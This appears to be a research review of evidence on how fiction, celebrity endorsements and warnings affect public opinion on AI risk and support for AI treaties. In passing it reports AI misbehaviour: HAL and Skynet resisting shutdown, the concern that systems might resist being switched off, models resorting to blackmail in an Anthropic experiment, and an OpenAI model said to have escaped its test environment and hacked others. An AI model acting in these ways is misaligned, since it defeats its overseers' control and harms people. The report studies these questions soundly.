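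Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term used in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. Americans mention fiction more often. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 adults what first came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% named science fiction, but only 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

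People can absorb an idea from a film and forget where they got it. The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave have proposed that audiences combine fiction and fact into what they call "synthetic experiences", rather than keeping only the facts (Lawyers, Guns & Money, *Tom Clancy novels shaped American foreign policy*, 2018). If they are right, someone might picture AI as a walking robot because of a film they saw at 12, and never think of the film when answering a survey. Counting how often people mention films would then underestimate the films' influence.

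In a newer poll, OpenAI's *R2 or T2?*, 29% of people said that portrayals of AI on screen made them optimistic about real AI, 28% said pessimistic, and 42% said the portrayals had no effect on them. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. But the nearly even split between optimism and pessimism fits other evidence that science fiction contains friendly machines as well as murderous ones.

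### Why viewing and belief are hard to untangle

In March 2020, 67% of Americans who often watched science fiction wanted more work on developing AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch it, according to the University of Delaware. The films may make people like AI, or people who already like technology may choose to watch them. The gap could also come from a third factor, since young men, for example, might be keener than average on both science fiction and AI even if neither affects the other.

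Brewer and colleagues analysed the same survey in more detail. After controlling for age, sex, education, politics and other habits, they found that people who watched more science fiction were not significantly more supportive of AI. About six months later, they interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. This helps show which came first, because a change of mind in September cannot have caused viewing habits in March. Science fiction viewing did not predict any change in support for AI, whereas following technology news predicted a rise.

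Science fiction tended to go with growing support among people who followed a lot of technology news, and with falling support among those who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues. These combined effects explained less than 1% of the differences between people. The study could also have missed an earlier influence, since most adults had seen decades of films before the first interview and six more months would add little.

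*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans about their sources of information on AI. Almost as many named entertainment (560) as news (572). Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

Nader and his colleagues found that 24% of people who considered screen portrayals of AI realistic thought AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who did not. Among the people who took a side on realism, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already expect machines to take over have good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. People who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI overall, the opposite of what one would expect if the films had frightened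 them.

These results may be weak and contradictory partly because "science fiction" covers too much. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, points out that American films and television vary widely in how they treat robots that kill. When Nader's respondents chose the images they associated with AI, more picked helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527). *Optimus Primed* cites research in which people who recalled more robots from films, especially ones they had felt sorry for, were less anxious about robots. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, found that science fiction viewers were more likely to support AI art and also more likely to expect image generators to take jobs, a combination that a single scale from "for" to "against" would miss.

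### The killer-robot experiment

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran an experiment to get better evidence of cause and effect. They wanted to settle an argument about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose opponents said it was using Hollywood to scare the public. They published the results in a 2018 paper, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No*, and explained them for general readers on Good Authority, a political science website.

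Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They showed everyone a list of popular films and television series, several of them about killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half the sample answered this before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and the other half answered it afterwards. Psychologists call asking about the films first "priming", because it brings them to mind just before people give their opinion. If memories of *The Terminator* make people fear autonomous weapons, the primed half should have opposed the weapons more. Young and Carpenter also varied the wording, asking some people about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons.

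Neither change made a significant difference across the whole sample, which is the "no" in the paper's title. People opposed the weapons at similar rates whatever the researchers called them and whether or not they had just been thinking about films.

Young and Carpenter concluded that a film affects someone's view of a weapons policy only if that person is deeply familiar with science fiction. People who had seen many of the films opposed autonomous weapons more than others did, especially if they had answered the film questions first. In Young and Carpenter's open-ended survey, few people gave science fiction as a reason for their fears, and most wrote about morality or military tactics.

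This is good evidence about the campaign's name. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found no difference in support between "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". The name did seem to affect media coverage, so it gained attention without frightening people who were not already worried.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of films themselves, because Young and Carpenter could randomly choose who was reminded of films but not who had spent 30 years watching them. The fans may have opposed the weapons because of the films, or because people who enjoy science fiction also tend to think hard about technology. If the phrase "autonomous weapons" already made most people think of the Terminator, a reminder would do little, and both halves of the sample would have given the same answers even if the films had shaped everyone's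 opinion.

The result for fans is also less certain than the result for the whole sample. If fans were the keenest tenth of the sample, for example, each half would have about 50 of them, and the two groups' answers would have to differ by around 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance.

Other surveys suggest that people frightened by films are unlikely to account for most of the opposition. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* described opposition as strongest among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. Soldiers' worries about weapons that choose their own targets are presumably based on more than films like *The Terminator*.

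### Whether *The Terminator* helps or hurts

Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger who criticised *Slaughterbots*, says he is "struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons" (quoted in ICDS, 2018, an Estonian defence research centre). He wonders whether people would fear such machines at all if James Cameron had not made the films. On this view, campaigners can skip the hardest part of their explanation because people can already picture what could go wrong.

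Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested that idea in an experiment within the American survey of March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements, and some neither. The researchers also randomly showed people either no pictures or one of three sets: ordinary voice assistants; friendly robots; or a Terminator, the Skynet logo and the Marvel villain Ultron. Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly, and banning it.

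The film villains had no significant effect by themselves. Combined with the sentence about the end of humanity, they produced the lowest support for AI, 2.22 on a scale from 0 to 4. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants and read the optimistic sentence. Changing both the words and the pictures made a modest difference of about half a point. The results suggest that a picture of the Terminator is of little use to a campaign without an argument to go with it. But Bingaman and colleagues used one sentence and a few still images, so a full-length film might do more.

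The opposite complaint is that *The Terminator* makes the danger look ridiculous. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* describes a member of the public in a British focus group on AI in medicine who had first come across AI in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and thought it was "a fantasy world". Among Nader's respondents, 49% called the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI unrealistic and 35% realistic.

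The complaint doesn't apply to the whole genre. In the same survey, 51% found *I, Robot* realistic, although it also has robots rising against humans, and 57% said the same of the television series *Black Mirror*. In OpenAI's poll, only 14% said that screen portrayals of AI would never come true, while 54% said they were already happening or would in time. None of these surveys shows how people who laugh at *The Terminator* respond to the same warning from a scientist. The best evidence that a far-fetched film can make people take a danger less seriously comes from the Norwich cinema-goers who thought extreme weather less likely after seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, but that film was about climate change rather than AI.

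Many researchers object that the films show the wrong danger. They worry about software that pursues a goal without regard for people, which could be dangerous without having a body or hating anyone. The public tends to imagine robots. A quarter of the people who described AI for Cave and colleagues mentioned them, as did 554 of the 1,936 Americans in Brewer's survey, and 37% of Nader's respondents chose robots or androids when asked for one word. Films have probably contributed to this association, but it is not simply a mistake, because engineers do put AI into robots.

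There is less evidence on malice, because none of these surveys asked whether people expect a dangerous AI to hate them or merely to ignore their interests. The films rely less on malice than their reputation suggests. HAL kills after discovering that the astronauts plan to disconnect it. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off. Both plots resemble a standard worry among AI safety researchers, that a system might resist shutdown because it could no longer finish its task.

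The distinction matters to a treaty campaign because someone who fears an evil machine may trust a well-meaning company to build a kind one. A participant in one of Nader's focus groups came closer to the researchers' worry than most films do, expecting a machine "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" to destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

A last complaint is that these stories draw attention away from harm that AI is already causing. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said this about stories of superintelligence. One said such stories are easy to tell but do not necessarily describe the greatest risk. Emily Bender makes much the same argument against *The AI Doc*.

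Nader's respondents did not seem very distracted by science fiction. When asked what AI can do, 624 chose replacing human jobs and 532 chose surveillance, but only 228 chose taking over the world. This fits the Seismic Foundation's finding that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. Brewer's survey points slightly the other way. When people answered in their own words, 56 mentioned AI ending the world or taking over, more than mentioned surveillance (39) or job losses (38).

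These figures show which worries are common, but not whether one worry displaces another. People might have cared even more about surveillance had they never seen *The Terminator*. Testing for displacement requires an experiment, which other researchers have run using warnings about extinction.

Nearly all this evidence also predates ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Few people had knowingly talked to an AI system before then, and fiction probably had more influence when people had no experience of AI to compare it with.

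### Fiction that reached presidents

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) points to research suggesting that popular culture shaped how policymakers understood security problems during the Cold War. The best-known example involving computers is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and almost starts a war by playing what he thinks is a game.

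Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), he described the plot a few days later to a meeting of advisers and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, an early federal policy on protecting government computers.

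Kaplan wrote more than 30 years later and relied heavily on participants' memories, so Vessey's line may have improved with retelling. The meeting is better established, because Reagan's biographer Lou Cannon had already described the president telling lawmakers the story of the film. The case is stronger than the one for *The Day After* because the film led Reagan to ask a specific question, and officials went to find the answer.

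The directive might have been issued even without *WarGames*, which came out fifteen months earlier. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about computer break-ins since 1967, and the film's writers had consulted him. In the summer of 1983, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee also made national news by getting into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. The film probably sped up a policy that specialists already wanted.

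Reagan also acted on only part of the film's warning, and the film-makers had no say in which part. *WarGames* is as much about the folly of letting a machine control nuclear weapons as it is about hackers, but the directive dealt with computer security. It gave the National Security Agency a large role in protecting civilian government systems, which alarmed Congress into passing a law in 1987 to limit that role.

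Joe Biden's case is more recent, and there is much less evidence for it. In October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which has no robot body and sinks a submarine by deceiving its crew. Reed said that if Biden had not been worried about AI before, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

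Reed was in the room and spoke on the record within months, so there is little reason to doubt that Biden saw the film. But Reed is a single witness who worked on the order, and he told this appealing story on the day the White House announced it. He did not say that the film caused the order, and the dates make that unlikely. Biden had met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film came out, and seven companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments by late July.

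Both presidents could act on their own authority, which is much easier than negotiating a treaty, but such actions are also easier to undo. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Stories as training data

A newer objection to stories about hostile AI is that AI systems learn from them. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text, including science fiction and campaigners' own warnings. In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that such text might teach models to behave like the dangerous AI it describes. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) by training fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding many documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose harmful actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the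 rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Later training reduced these differences but did not remove them. Tice and colleagues used documents generated for the study, so they did not measure the effect of existing novels or film scripts. Even if those have a similar effect, one more warning film would add very little to what is already in the training data, and AI companies can leave it out or outweigh it with other text. Before the study appeared, Aaron Silverbook had already won a grant from the blogger Scott Alexander's programme to produce about 5,000 AI-written novels in which AI turns out well.

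## Experiments on celebrity endorsement, stories and warnings about AI

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a message, so people's choices about what to watch or read can't explain the result. Researchers have tested celebrity endorsements and persuasive stories this way for decades, mostly with products and health advice. Tests of warnings about AI are more recent and less common, and several have no comparison group. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an artist or a work of art changes support for an AI treaty.

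### Famous names

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If about two-thirds of people's ratings on a 0-to-100 scale are within 25 points of the average, one standard deviation is roughly 25 points, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about 5 points.

On that scale, celebrity endorsements had an average effect of about one point across 46 studies with 10,357 participants, published up to April 2016. That is too small to distinguish from zero. Compared with no endorsement, they improved people's opinion of the endorsed thing by about 6 points, but they had no average effect on what people noticed, knew or intended to do. A quality seal or an award did about 11 points better than a celebrity.

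Effects varied widely around the average. The best combination, a male actor who suited an unfamiliar product and simply appeared with it, raised opinions by about 22 points. The worst, a female model who did not suit the product and openly recommended it, lowered them by about 24. These two figures are rough because the statistical model divides 46 studies among many combinations. It is easier to believe that a good match matters, since it also makes sense that people would trust a cyclist about bicycles.

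Online creators seem to do better than traditional stars. In *Do Influencers Influence?*, Lee, Walter and colleagues combined 39 experiments with 13,766 participants and found that social media influencers advertised products more effectively than brands did. In a larger set of 135 experiments, influencers also outperformed celebrities. This is mildly encouraging for campaigns that recruit YouTubers, but creators can't vouch for a forecast of human extinction from experience, as they can for a shampoo they have used.

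The best evidence that a celebrity can change votes concerns Oprah Winfrey, who endorsed Barack Obama in May 2007, before he won the Democratic presidential nomination. Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, estimated her effect without asking anyone how they had voted:

1. They used subscriptions to Winfrey's magazine in each county as a measure of her local popularity.
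2. They compared those figures with Obama's share of the vote, adjusting for differences in race, sex, income and other factors.
3. They repeated the comparison using sales of books she had recommended.
4. They checked whether the same counties had already favoured Obama in his 2004 Senate primary in Illinois, or Democrats in earlier Senate elections.

Obama's vote share was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties where the magazine's circulation was 10% higher. The earlier elections showed no such pattern, and donations to Obama rose more in those counties after the endorsement. Garthwaite and Moore credited Winfrey with about a million votes, or about 3% of the roughly 35 million cast in the contest.

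Readers of magazines similar to Winfrey's were, if anything, less likely to vote for Obama, so the usual explanation, that her readers would have liked him anyway, is unconvincing. However, no adjustment fully removes the differences between magazine readers and their neighbours.

The larger problem is that few celebrities are like Winfrey. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club, sales rose from about 12,000 copies in the previous three months to 643,000 in the next three. She had also never endorsed a candidate before, so voters did not associate her with a political side. She was asking Democrats to choose one Democrat over another, without requiring them to change their minds about any issue. A campaign for a superintelligence ban usually has to explain what superintelligence is before it can ask for support.

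An endorsement can also reduce support. Garthwaite and Moore describe a field experiment in Pennsylvania in which voters learned that a liberal group had endorsed two Democratic candidates. Republicans who heard this became less likely to vote for the candidates.

### Stories

Stories have a more reliable effect than celebrity endorsements. In 2016 the communication researchers Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined experiments in which people read, heard or watched a story. The stories moved people's beliefs and attitudes towards their message, with correlations of 0.17 for beliefs and 0.19 for attitudes, which convert to about 9 or 10 points out of 100.

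Any competent message would probably achieve most of that. In 2015, Fuyuan Shen and two colleagues compared stories with other kinds of health message and found that stories had an advantage of only about 3 points. Video and audio stories had an advantage, but printed stories had no clear advantage. Another group found that year that statistics changed beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more effect on people's intentions. If this applies to AI, a campaign might use an argument to convince people of the danger and a film to get them to write to a politician.

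It is less clear how long the effects last. Corinna Oschatz and Caroline Marker reviewed the few experiments that questioned people again later, and found that stories kept their advantage over other messages. In a German experiment from 2007, a story's effect on beliefs grew over two weeks, perhaps because readers remembered the claims and forgot that they came from fiction. The climate stories that Schneider-Mayerson tested had no significant effect after a month. These results could all be right if the effects fade slowly, or at different rates depending on how much other news people hear about the subject.

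### Articles and videos about extinction

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory ran one of the first tests of warnings about AI on the public. It surveyed 500 American and Dutch people, 50 per survey, before and after they read an article or watched a video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The Observatory also asked them to name three things that might wipe out humanity. After the article or video, about 40% ranked AI higher than before or named it for the first time.

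In a second round in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven items on 350 Americans. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down advanced AI development, raised the average estimate of extinction risk most, by 11 percentage points. A milder *Time* article, which the Observatory's founder had co-written, raised it by about 4 points.

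The Observatory suggested that trusted news outlets are more persuasive. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News, whose items mostly did worse. But the items also differed in content. *The Economist* explained how to stop AI "going rogue", while the Fox video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI. The groups were also small. With 50 people, a result of 50% could easily reflect a true figure anywhere from 36% to 64%.

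The Existential Risk Observatory also asked 300 of the Americans about policy, so this is the closest thing to a test of support for a treaty. The share who wanted the US government to pause the training of models more capable than GPT-4, if companies did not quickly do so themselves, rose from 22% to 35%. It reached 52% among those who saw a CNBC interview with Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, and did not rise among Fox viewers or readers.

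A national pause of at least six months is a much smaller request than an international ban, yet only about a third of participants gave a clear yes right after hearing the case for concern. Another third said maybe. The Marcus interview also explicitly argued for a six-month pause, so its viewers may partly have been repeating what they had just heard.

As in Noah Wilson's pilot study, there was no control group in either round, so some of the change may have come from participants answering the same questions twice.

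### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event was a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

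The change in the median makes the event sound more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the answer of the person in the middle. If a few people near the middle move up one range, the median can jump by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who completed both surveys gave the same answer each time.

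These people had also chosen to attend an evening talk about extinction, and 93% already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk should be a global priority. About half of the roughly 180 attendees did not complete both surveys, including 40 who answered only the first. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average change is too high. Soares also co-wrote the study, although he and Kestin published the less favourable figures too.

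Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's mean rose by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The groups are very small, but the results suggest that a campaign gains more from people new to the subject than from those who already follow it.

### The "Doomsday" articles

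In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI as though it were a person, for example by writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe. In their experiment with 815 Americans, such wording made little or no difference, although critics of AI hype often say it misleads the public.

To check that reading could change anyone's views, Hou and colleagues gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's report on the experiment in which AI models resorted to blackmail. After exclusions, 97 people remained in this group.

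Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Because a five-point scale has four steps, these drops equal 10 and 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement that humans might lose control, the measure that matters most to treaty campaigners, fell slightly, but the result was inconclusive.

This odd result probably came from a change in the questions. Before the reading, Hou and colleagues asked about fairly mild claims, such as whether people might rely too much on AI. Afterwards they asked about stronger ones, such as whether humans might be unable to switch off an advanced system. People who had read neutral articles about language models answered the same questions, so they are a fairer comparison.

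| Change after reading, in points out of 100 | "Doomsday" articles | Neutral articles on language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is positive | −10 | +3 | 13 |
| Safety testing works | −8 | +6 | 14 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −4 | −9 | 5 |

By this measure, the warnings may have made people slightly more worried about losing control, though the 5-point gap could be due to chance. The articles did more to lower people's opinion of AI in general. That might help a campaign for regulation of any kind, but it is weaker evidence that readers took in the specific argument for a superintelligence ban.

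### Whether extinction warnings distract people

The best experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, as Emily Bender and others have complained. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

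People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 points out of 100. The third experiment found a smaller difference on a ten-point scale, about 3 points out of 100, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

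Extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI slightly more capable of causing present harms as well. In the second, people who saw them rated the impact of present harms about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, but this result was borderline, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

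This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It does not fully answer the critics, because survey respondents can rate every danger highly. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if the public continued to worry about all of them. Testing this would require records of news coverage and legislation.

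The differences in these randomised experiments were smaller than most of the changes the Observatory measured, possibly because a control group removes some false effects. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, though, because five headlines are also much less to read than a full article.

### Who speaks, and about what

Campaigners would like to know whether a warning works better coming from a scientist, an actor or a YouTuber, but testing this would require giving each of them the same words. The Observatory's 2022 tests included a video by PewDiePie, one of the world's most popular YouTubers, and another featuring Elon Musk, but the videos had different content. A 2025 experiment with 2,142 Americans did vary the messenger, but it compared a scientist with a journalist, and the message was about AI's effect on the environment.

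Videos did better than articles in the Observatory's first round, but they were not versions of the same text, so the difference may be due to content rather than format. No published test appears to have compared a story about superintelligence with an argument making the same points.

There is a little more evidence on which subjects to raise. In July and August 2026 the American research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to separate groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one argument for safety guardrails worked with men and women of both ideologies. The argument starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, then describes the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment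 and hacked others, and only then turns to future catastrophe.

Dial tests measure how people react to a sentence while they hear it, not what they believe the next day, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Asking for guardrails is also a much smaller request than asking for an international ban.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) goes further and argues that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. The Seismic Foundation and its co-authors think people avoid dwelling on their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate superintelligence to anything in their own lives. They add that the well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk got a lot of attention, but that there is little evidence it increased public interest in regulation.

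The Centre for Future Generations, which co-authored a study testing messages on 1,063 people, reported that risks to jobs and children were stronger themes. This fits surveys in which people worry most about present harms. Jobs and children may be good topics to start with, as Engagious also found. But laws other than a treaty could satisfy people with those worries, so a treaty campaign eventually has to explain why those worries are a reason for a treaty.

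*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment on which policies people prefer, rather than how messages affect them. In it, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal randomly favoured either safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

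Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The US and China are the two countries whose participation matters most to a superintelligence treaty. The proposals covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people might answer differently about extinction, which no country can protect itself from alone. But a campaign that frightens Americans about AI could still leave them wanting an American law instead of a treaty.

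### What happens outside the laboratory

Researchers pay participants to concentrate. Hou and colleagues, for example, gave each participant $16.50 and excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. But on social media, most people stop watching early. If a clip shifts the opinions of those who finish it by 10 points, has no effect on anyone else, and 15% of viewers finish, the average shift is 1.5 points. Many people see only a film's advertising. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the trailer for *The AI Doc* had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026, about 55 times the film's likely cinema audience. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of the trailer alone.

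In a real campaign, fans may have watched a creator for years, a film can lead to conversations with friends, and a viewer may see the same warning many times. A few minutes with an unfamiliar article can't reproduce any of this, so the experiments could underestimate the effect of a long campaign as well as overestimate the effect of a single video.

None of these AI studies included a follow-up survey. The Existential Risk Observatory relied instead on research about newspaper opinion pieces for its figures that 15–20% of readers change their opinion and about half of those changes last. It had placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a claimed readership of 1.2 million. At those rates, the articles would have had a lasting effect on the opinions of 90,000 to 120,000 people, but only if everyone who read the newspapers also read the articles.

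Participants may also give the answers they think researchers want, especially when they answer questions about extinction both before and after watching a video about it. The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for this problem in 2019 by telling people in online experiments what the researchers expected to find, and it hardly changed their answers. That result is reassuring about experiments like those of Hoes and Gilardi, where each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with, but less so about the Harvard audience, who had just met the speaker.

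Finally, almost nobody in these studies heard the other side. At Harvard, Kestin raised objections, including that language models might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. But Soares could answer each one. Outside the studies, AI companies and their political groups have much more money than the campaigns. In experiments by the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel each other out.

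A proper test of artists would have an actor, a scientist and an unknown person deliver the same script about a treaty, show a fourth group something unrelated, and question everyone again a month later. It would need many more people than the Observatory used. A common rule for the size of each group is:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

If responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 1,100 people in each group, or 16 × (25 ÷ 3)², to reliably detect a difference of 3 points. With 50 people in each group, it can reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, which is a larger effect than most messages have.

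### When a famous name or a story should help

Celebrities have the most effect when they suit the subject. The Statement on Superintelligence does fairly well on this count because its signatories include people from outside acting. Transformer noted that among them are the Pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the former military chief Mike Mullen and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Catholics, soldiers and engineers each have a signatory to take seriously. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt himself told people not to listen to an actor. Actors are natural spokespeople on deepfakes, but less so on whether a computer could escape human control.

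Endorsements also work better for things people don't yet know, so they may be losing influence as more people learn about AI risk and form their own opinions. In the Existential Risk Observatory's tests of December 2022, about 7% of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing anything. By 2026 the figure for Americans was 34%, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

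In advertising, celebrities who simply appeared with a product were more effective than those who openly recommended it. Signing a statement is an open recommendation. A science presenter who explores the subject in an ordinary video is closer to a celebrity who simply appears with a product, as long as viewers believe the presenter's interest is genuine. Sponsorship makes viewers less likely to believe this, because an honest campaign has to disclose that it paid.

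Winfrey's other advantages are harder to copy. Many Hollywood actors have supported political candidates for years, so conservatives may discount their warnings. A creator with little record in party politics, such as Mark Rober, is more comparable to her. But Winfrey's fans could act on her advice by voting in the next primary, whereas supporters of an AI treaty have no referendum to vote in. ControlAI partly makes up for this by helping people write to their representatives.

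A story should help a campaign most if it absorbs people and includes the policy the campaign wants. *Artificial* contains no policy proposal, and *Writing Doom* is largely a debate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes closest to meeting both conditions, with a fictional account of an AI taking over and a call for an international halt. But it is a book, and printed stories had no clear advantage over ordinary messages in the health studies.

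The campaigns are probably right to look for newcomers to the subject on YouTube, since newcomers at Harvard changed their views much more than experts did. A general science channel should reach far more newcomers than a public lecture on extinction, although viewers can leave before the hour is over.

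## What polls and political results show

In experiments, warnings about AI usually shifted opinion by a few points. If the campaigns had shifted national opinion by a similar amount, the change should appear in polls that repeat a question over several years. Americans became much more concerned about AI, but most of the rise came in 2023, before most of the campaigns' work with artists and creators.

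### Opinion since 2022

Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited, more concerned, or equally both. According to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023 and has changed little since. During those eight months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, and newspapers reported experts' warnings about extinction. In Britain, YouGov (2023), which had been asking for six years, found a 10-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival.

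In two other American poll series, concern about AI fell and then recovered. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good dropped from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39%. YouGov asks a question closer to the campaigns' message: how concerned people are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and 43% were that November (YouGov, 2023). The share had fallen to 36% by late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, but was back at 43% by June 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

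| Share of Americans | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |

YouGov does not appear to have repeated the extinction question in 2026. "Concerned" is ambiguous, since someone can think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned about it. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who named AI as a possible cause of extinction rose several-fold between 2022 and 2026. The campaigns may therefore have made the idea that AI could cause extinction better known without making people more worried about AI overall.

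Young adults are an exception to the flat trend. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Young people watch a lot of online video, so any effect of creators would most likely appear among them. But half of the rise happened by June 2025, before the Statement on Superintelligence, the Frame Fellowship and *The AI Doc*. Expected job losses are at least as good an explanation, since the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% over the same two years.

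### How the wording changes the answer

Campaigners often quote polls by groups that share some of their aims. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), 64% of American adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to 137%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 37% agreed with both, even though a pause and slow development are different policies. Many respondents probably wanted caution in general, not a particular plan.

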